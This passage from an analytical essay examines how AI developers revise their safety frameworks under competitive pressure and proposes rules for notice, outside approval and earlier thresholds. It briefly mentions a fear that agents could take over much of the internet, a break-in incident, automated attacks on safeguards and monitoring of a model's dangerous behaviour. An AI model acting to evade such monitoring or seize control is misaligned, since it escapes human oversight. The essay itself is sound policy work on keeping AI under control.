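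It is also weaker when the first release is reversible. A company can withdraw or repair a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A second dangerous model makes withdrawing or repairing the first less useful, because users can switch to the second.

The reasoning can also become circular, with two companies each continuing because they expect the other to. Both predictions are then correct, but neither company has considered what would happen if they agreed to stop. A company in the lead has even less of an excuse to continue, because no rival has yet created the risk it would be adding to.

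### Signs of learning and signs of pressure

Outsiders have to infer a company's motives from when it changed a rule and what evidence it offered. A change looks more like a response to competitive pressure if it comes just before a model would have triggered the old rule, if the company offers no new evidence, and if it could have given the same reason when it wrote the rule. The table shows which of these signs are present in four of the main revisions.

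| Revision | Was a model close to triggering the old rule? | Did new evidence accompany the change? | Was the reason foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion, April 2025 | Fairly close: one product had scored a level below the limit | No, only new criteria | Mostly |
| Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3, May 2025 | Yes, eight days before activation | No, only an argument | Yes |
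| Google redefines its weapons threshold, September 2025 | Fairly close: a model had reached the alert threshold | Not until its November report | Partly |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Close for AI research, less clearly so for biology | Yes on ambiguous tests, no on the effects of pausing | Yes for competition, less so for the tests |

The exclusion of insiders looks most like a response to competitive pressure. Version 3.0 is harder to judge. According to Thomas, Anthropic's staff could read early discussions of a similar policy in January 2025, thirteen months before version 3.0 was released, and drafts close to the final text were widely visible for at least the last three months. So the change did not originate as a response to Claude Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic was struggling to show was below its AI research threshold. But the long drafting period doesn't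 settle the motive, because the company could also foresee the expensive higher levels a year ahead.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' frameworks and found that three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. This alone doesn't prove competitive pressure, since companies that promised too much at first would also mostly loosen their policies as they learned more.

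How developers disclosed the changes is harder to reconcile with learning. By Zhu's strict standard, their own accounts did not identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. A company that has found a mistake in its policy has good reason to say so. Carelessness could explain some omissions, but it would not obviously lead a company to omit more weakenings than strengthenings. It may explain part of the gap if deletions are easier to overlook than additions when someone writes a changelog. An AI system did the first round of coding, and no other person coded the changes independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages are less certain than the finding that weakenings went unidentified more often.

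The pressure view also implies a prediction that has not come true so far. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Google's next revision, two months later, mostly tightened its framework. OpenAI reinterpreted its rule for Critical models that August but did not loosen the text.

### Restraint without a promise

Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said Anthropic had withheld Mythos for four months for safety reasons and had turned away firms under Chinese control. If so, Anthropic held back after it no longer had to, which it probably would not have done if it were responding only to competitive pressure.

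Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin of Encode, whose nine complaints about Anthropic included version 3.0, its $500 billion of computing deals and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility and listed choices Anthropic had made that helped safety at a commercial cost. Mowshowitz agreed that these choices had been expensive, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

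Non-binding goals have also produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished its automated system for attacking its own safeguards in October, almost three months early. Anthropic compared the system with bug bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Meeting this goal early supports Karnofsky's belief that ambitious but achievable goals can motivate a company. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if a goal required it to delay a model, since this one did not.

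Amodei responded to bad news during the year as he should have, by becoming more cautious and giving specific evidence for the change. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. By September 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He cited the sudden acceleration of AI research since the summer and the Hugging Face incident, and feared that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

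On 30 November Anthropic acted on this view. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead.

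The six-week delay is good evidence against the claim that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible. But it may not have been much of a sacrifice, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. One day's trading in a newly listed company proves little, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit that he was wrong about Anthropic if it paused for an extended period at an important cost. Whether this delay meets that condition depends on what rivals do during the six weeks.

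Competition still seems to limit how far Anthropic will go alone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. A short trial is a sensible way to begin, but it is less than a quarter of the delay the company would like the law to impose on everyone.

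The change of mind has also affected Anthropic's conduct more than its promises. The ambiguous tests and hostile politics of the previous two years led the company to remove a binding commitment, whereas the more alarming evidence of 2026 led to a delay, staff transfers and proposals for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's voluntary measures as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. Until it does, Anthropic can abandon them without revising its policy.

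## What revision rules would keep commitments credible?

Developers have to be able to revise their safety frameworks, because nobody can write good thresholds for models that don't exist yet. But they have the most reason to weaken a commitment just as it starts to constrain them. Two rules would do the most to prevent this. A model already close to a threshold would stay under the old version of the framework, and any loosening would require outside approval. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not adopted either rule.

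### Notice and reasons

Under a notice rule, a developer publishes each proposed change some weeks before it takes effect and answers the main comments. Even 30 days' notice would have mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May and activated the standard on 22 May. The exclusion could not have taken effect until 13 June, so for the standard's first three weeks Anthropic would have had to meet the stricter version or admit that it didn't.

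In 2023, METR asked developers not to rush changes, but companies promise very little notice. Anthropic commits to publishing a new version "prior to or on its effective date", which can mean no notice, and California's SB 53 allows publication up to 30 days after a change. A month-long comment period would delay changes, which is a good reason to exempt those that tighten a policy. Developers could still ignore the comments, so the main benefit is that employees, regulators and customers could act on what they learn while the old rule still applies.

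SB 53 and the EU Code already require developers to explain their changes, and a good explanation lets critics challenge the reasoning. When Anthropic reworded its AI research threshold in July 2026, it described a case in which overall progress was steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI. It decided that this case would not cross the threshold, because progress might continue at the same pace rather than accelerate. A critic can answer that such a company would already depend on AI for much of its research, which is itself dangerous.

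A company can easily find a reason for almost any change, though, so requiring evidence is more demanding. The developer would have to say what it has learned since it wrote the old rule, and what the old and new rules each require of its most capable model. Anthropic could have met this test in February 2026 for its ambiguous biology results, but hardly for its claim that a unilateral pause would make the world less safe.

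### Keeping a close model under the old text

A model would stay under the policy text in force on the day it passed a warning line, or on the day the developer could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold. The developer could still rewrite the policy for later models. This rule would stop a company from moving a line that a model has just reached, as Google appeared to do with its weapons threshold in 2025.

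In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework while it still could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, Axios reported. Under this rule, a third version of the framework would not have released Astra from the requirement to halt development. But OpenAI published no new version and decided for itself what "halt" meant, so the rule would have achieved little unless it also covered reinterpretation.

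Anthropic's policy has the same gap. Its Responsible Scaling Officer proposes updates and is also responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The same official can therefore reach the same result by proposing an update or by reinterpreting the existing text, but the company promises to publish only the updates. The simplest remedy is to treat any new written interpretation as a policy update.

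However, the old text may be wrong, and developers often discover this only when a model nears the threshold. Google had a decent argument that its earlier weapons threshold measured what a model enabled people to do rather than the harm likely to follow. Following a mistaken commitment could waste months on useless safeguards. The revision rule therefore needs an exception for mistakes revealed by tests, with someone outside the company deciding whether the exception applies.

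### A higher bar for loosening

A developer could let changes that tighten its policy take effect immediately, but require more evidence and signatures for changes that loosen it. Existing policies already include parts of this idea. OpenAI must meet three conditions before it uses its marginal-risk clause, and Anthropic says it will try not to weaken its Roadmap goals merely because it is failing to meet them.

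American nuclear plants work under a similar rule. An operator may alter its plant without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only if the change would cause no more than a minimal increase in the risks covered by the plant's safety analysis. A riskier change needs a licence amendment, with public notice and a chance to request a hearing.

The written rule stayed strict, but it failed for years at the Millstone plant in Connecticut because inspectors did not enforce it. The operator routinely moved all of a reactor's fuel into the cooling pool during refuelling, although the safety analysis assumed that it would normally move about a third. After an engineer's complaints became public in 1996, the NRC kept all three reactors shut. Two stayed closed for more than two years, and the third never reopened.

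The NRC faces the opposite bar when it wants to tighten its own requirements. Unless a change is necessary for adequate protection, the agency must show that it would make existing plants substantially safer and that the benefit justifies the cost. After the Fukushima accident, NRC staff recommended filters on the vents of similar American reactors. Their estimates of the benefits fell short of the costs, and the commissioners never required the filters. The rule protects owners who built an expensive plant to one set of requirements. AI developers have a much weaker claim to such protection, because they replace their models every few months.

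The comparison with nuclear regulation fails mainly because AI developers control their own rules. A nuclear plant operator can't rewrite the rules it must follow, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every plant. An AI developer that adopted stricter requirements for loosening its commitments could later relax those requirements.

A high bar for loosening commitments might also discourage companies from making good ones. A company that can't easily take back a commitment will make fewer of them or word them vaguely. A bar that outsiders can waive when the evidence is good would deter companies less than a ban on loosening.

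### Who should approve a change

Someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can block a risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk, but it can't block a change to the policy itself.

Giving the Trust a veto over loosening commitments would cost Anthropic little money, though the company would lose some control and time. Outside reviewers could do the same job. Anthropic already has sensible criteria for choosing reviewers for its risk reports, such as avoiding teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with AI companies. Few organisations both meet that standard and know enough to judge the evidence, but Williams and Freund suggest that a commitment to work with such groups would encourage people to found them.

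Reviewers without a commercial stake lose nothing from delay, so they may block changes too readily, but they are more likely to be too accommodating if the company can replace them. The six METR evaluators working inside Anthropic, for example, stay there only as long as Anthropic lets them. A fixed term and a right to publish refusals would help, but they fall well short of legal authority.

### Conditions on rivals

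A developer that knows it won't pause alone should write the escape clause that Karnofsky suggested into its promise from the start, so that nobody relies on more than it will deliver. The developer gains less trust at first but avoids the time inconsistency that undid Anthropic's promise. But with such clauses, one careless company can release all the others from their promises.

Trade agreements have had rules for revising commitments since 1947. A government that had promised low tariffs could raise them temporarily if unforeseen developments led to a rise in imports that seriously injured its own producers. It then had to compensate its trading partners, or they could retaliate. Many governments avoided both consequences by pressing exporters into "voluntary" limits instead of using this rule. Japan, for example, restricted its car exports to the United States from 1981.

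In 1995 the new World Trade Organization (WTO) banned such arrangements and made the official escape clause easier to use, but it also required a public investigation and limited relief to four years, or eight with an extension. The United States used the clause in March 2002 to impose tariffs of up to 30 percent on steel. It planned to keep them for three years, but lifted them after about 20 months when it lost its WTO appeal and the European Union prepared to retaliate.

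An escape clause for AI could include the public investigation and time limit used in trade escape clauses. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause requires the company to announce a relaxation but sets no end date for it. Retaliation is harder to copy. In trade, customs officers count steel imports, and exporting countries hurt by a tariff can raise their own in return. Nobody outside an AI company can easily measure its safeguards, and the people at risk from a dangerous model have no comparable way to respond. Unlike a tariff, the release of a downloadable model also can't be completely reversed, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

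### Reviews tied to forecasts

SB 53 and the EU Code both require annual reviews, but forecasts can move a lot within a year, as they did in 2026. A developer could instead promise to review its policy within 30 days if a named outside forecast shortens the expected time until a dangerous capability by more than a third. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, which cut the remaining time by almost 40 percent, from about 3.6 years to 2.2. The rule would have triggered a review seven months before the much larger shift in November.

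Forecasters disagree by more than a decade about when AI capabilities will arrive, so a developer that could choose its forecaster later could justify almost any timetable. To prevent this, the developer would have to name several forecasters in advance. A forecast should also only start a review, never decide its outcome, because Anthropic used a forecast about its rivals' behaviour to drop its promise to pause.

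The Bank of England's inflation target shows that frequent review need not lead to constant change. The British Treasury has restated the target every year since 1997, and in the first quarter-century it changed the number only once, when it switched to a different price index. The Bank can't change the target itself. If inflation misses it by more than one percentage point, the governor must write a public letter explaining why and what the Bank will do about it. Inflation still passed 11 percent in 2022, but the failure was public and the target did not change.

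New Zealand, which pioneered inflation targets, loosened its original target of 0 to 2 percent. New agreements between the government and the central bank widened the range to 0 to 3 percent in 1996 and changed it to 1 to 3 percent in 2002. Inflation stayed low for most of the next two decades, so an institution can evidently loosen a commitment openly without losing its credibility. Independent statisticians publish the inflation rate, which helps a great deal, but no one publishes a comparable independent measure of dangerous capabilities. An AI developer also may not be able to undo a catastrophe, whereas a central bank can correct a missed target over the following two years.

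### Earlier thresholds

Many bad revisions happen because a company runs out of time, so a warning line should come early enough for it to build the safeguards. The worst case is a model that passes the line just after a test, since the developer learns of it only at the next one. If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, and *t* is the time between tests plus the time needed to build the safeguards, in years, the warning line must sit below the real threshold by a factor of

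buffer = *g*ᵗ.

With three months between tests and six months of building, *t* is 0.75. At tenfold growth the developer needs a buffer of about 5.6, so the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy would have been just enough. At hundredfold growth it needs a buffer of about 32.

Of the measures in use, Google's alert thresholds and tracked levels come closest to early thresholds with lighter safeguards. Anthropic says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research, with lighter safeguards, but it had not done so by version 3.4 of its policy. Earlier thresholds produce more false alarms, and a company that sees many of them may learn to explain them away. A lighter response makes false alarms less disruptive, so the company has less reason to dispute them. Earlier thresholds also assume that developers can infer danger from compute, which Anthropic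 found in 2024 that it couldn't do with confidence.

### Slowing down together

None of these rules removes the competitive pressure on companies to loosen their commitments. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" that addressed this pressure. They warned that AI research could soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

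The letter's full text appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, which reports 1,224 signatures. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. In an early tally, almost 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with about 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was notably absent.

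The letter requested tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, called this "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge was fairly likely or almost certain to collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz replied that stronger wording would have cost signatures. That is probably true, but a company can also endorse a letter like this without changing what it does.

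Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. OpenAI's pause in August and Anthropic's delay in November suggest that the incentive to defect is somewhat weaker than that, at least for pauses of a few weeks. The companies still say they need a common rule for longer pauses.

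Amodei proposed such a rule on 30 November. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but wants legislation based on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block releases, training runs and internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk.
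3. Outside evaluators receive roughly the same access as employees.
4. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, companies may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. A qualified agency blocks models that reach capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh (2026) observes in *AI*, a newsletter post about who will write the rules in 2027, that combining the second and fifth principles comes close to creating a licence to train. Developers would also lose control of the most important revisions, because a company could no longer change a threshold that its own model was about to cross. The agency could still change its thresholds under political pressure, so it would need revision rules too. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, a reasonable request after the government's treatment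 of Fable 5 in June.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also agreed that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. But he doubted Amodei's apparent assumption that careful engineering and moderate caution are enough to make superintelligence safe.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time the proposals would gain. The median estimates are all highly uncertain.

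| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These figures assume that companies apply the wait to every new model throughout the acceleration. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the delay to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

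Lifland wants governments to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. Amodei favours capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer, but Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is easier to state and check than a threshold, which depends on the contested judgements that have caused so much trouble in voluntary frameworks.

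In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when the only safe choice is to stop. He supposes, optimistically, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a decisive level, so a 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

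Others object to who is proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A common limit would benefit the leading company if it kept all the companies in their current order. The November proposals partly address this objection because they would give an outside agency power over Anthropic too, but Anthropic would have a strong influence on the proposals.

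OpenAI's plan relies less on government. In the essay Altman and Brockman published the same day, OpenAI called for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with proof of sufficient safeguards before each new threshold. Parekh notes that it named no enforcer. The commentator Stephen Downes read it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. An evolving limit does need a rule about who may change it and when.

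One possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to act as an assistant. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A numerical limit would be much harder to reinterpret than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize".

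But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became far more capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the limit, although less easily than a promise to write a good safety case. The three would accept the limit as one part of a larger system.

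### A model clause

Until a law arrives, a developer could add a clause like this to its own framework:

1. We will publish every proposed change 30 days before it takes effect, with a redline, our reasons, our evidence, and a statement of what the old and new texts require of our most capable model. Changes that only tighten the policy may take effect at once.
2. A change is a loosening if it requires less, later or of fewer models in any respect. New written interpretations count as changes.
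3. If we or our named outside forecasters see at least a one-in-four chance that a model will cross a threshold within six months, the current text continues to govern that model and its successors until the required safeguards are in place.
4. Any loosening needs the approval of our board and of an outside reviewer, who has a fixed term and no financial interest in the company and who will publish the decision.
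5. The reviewer may exempt a model covered by rule 3 from a requirement only if tests show that the requirement does not reduce the risk, or if a rival's released model has made it pointless. Exemptions last 60 days and are renewable.
6. Weakening this clause is itself a loosening.

Suppose a developer's framework has a threshold for models that can break into well-defended corporate networks without human help. Before releasing such a model or using it widely inside the company, the developer must secure the weights against criminal groups, block at least 95 percent of attack requests in jailbreak tests, and restrict advanced hacking features to vetted defenders. On 1 March, the developer forecasts that its next model will cross the threshold around 1 July, but the security work will take until 1 September.

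Rule 3 applies immediately, because a model with a median crossing date four months away has more than a 50% chance of crossing within six months. The developer's managers then propose several changes.

| Proposal | May the developer apply it to this model? |
|---|---|
| Monitor all internal use of the model | Yes, at once, because this is a tightening |
| Add a harder test that simulates complete attacks | Yes, but the model still crosses the threshold if the old tests show that it has |
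| Lower the blocking requirement from 95 to 90 percent | No, because twice as many attack requests would get through |
| Treat the weights as secure once the engineering work has begun | No, because this interpretation is a loosening |
| Give hospitals early access so that they can fix their own software | Yes, if they qualify as vetted defenders and the other two safeguards are ready |
| Drop the blocking requirement because a rival has released an equally capable open model | Only if the reviewer agrees that blocking has become pointless, and for 60 days at a time |

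The developer can still lower the requirement to 90 percent for unrelated future models if the board and the reviewer approve. For this model, the developer has to finish the security work sooner or wait two months after it crosses the threshold. A rival's open model might justify relaxing the protection against misuse, but not the monitoring for dangerous behaviour by the developer's own model.

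If new tests in May move the expected crossing to the following year, the old text still applies. Otherwise the developer could escape the commitment by revising its forecast. Such a false alarm does little harm, because rule 3 only freezes the wording, and the model needs the safeguards only if it reaches the threshold.

The developer could also ignore the clause. If the clause were in the framework it publishes under SB 53, ignoring it would probably violate the duty to follow that framework. But the maximum fine is $1 million, which is small compared with two months of a large developer's revenue.
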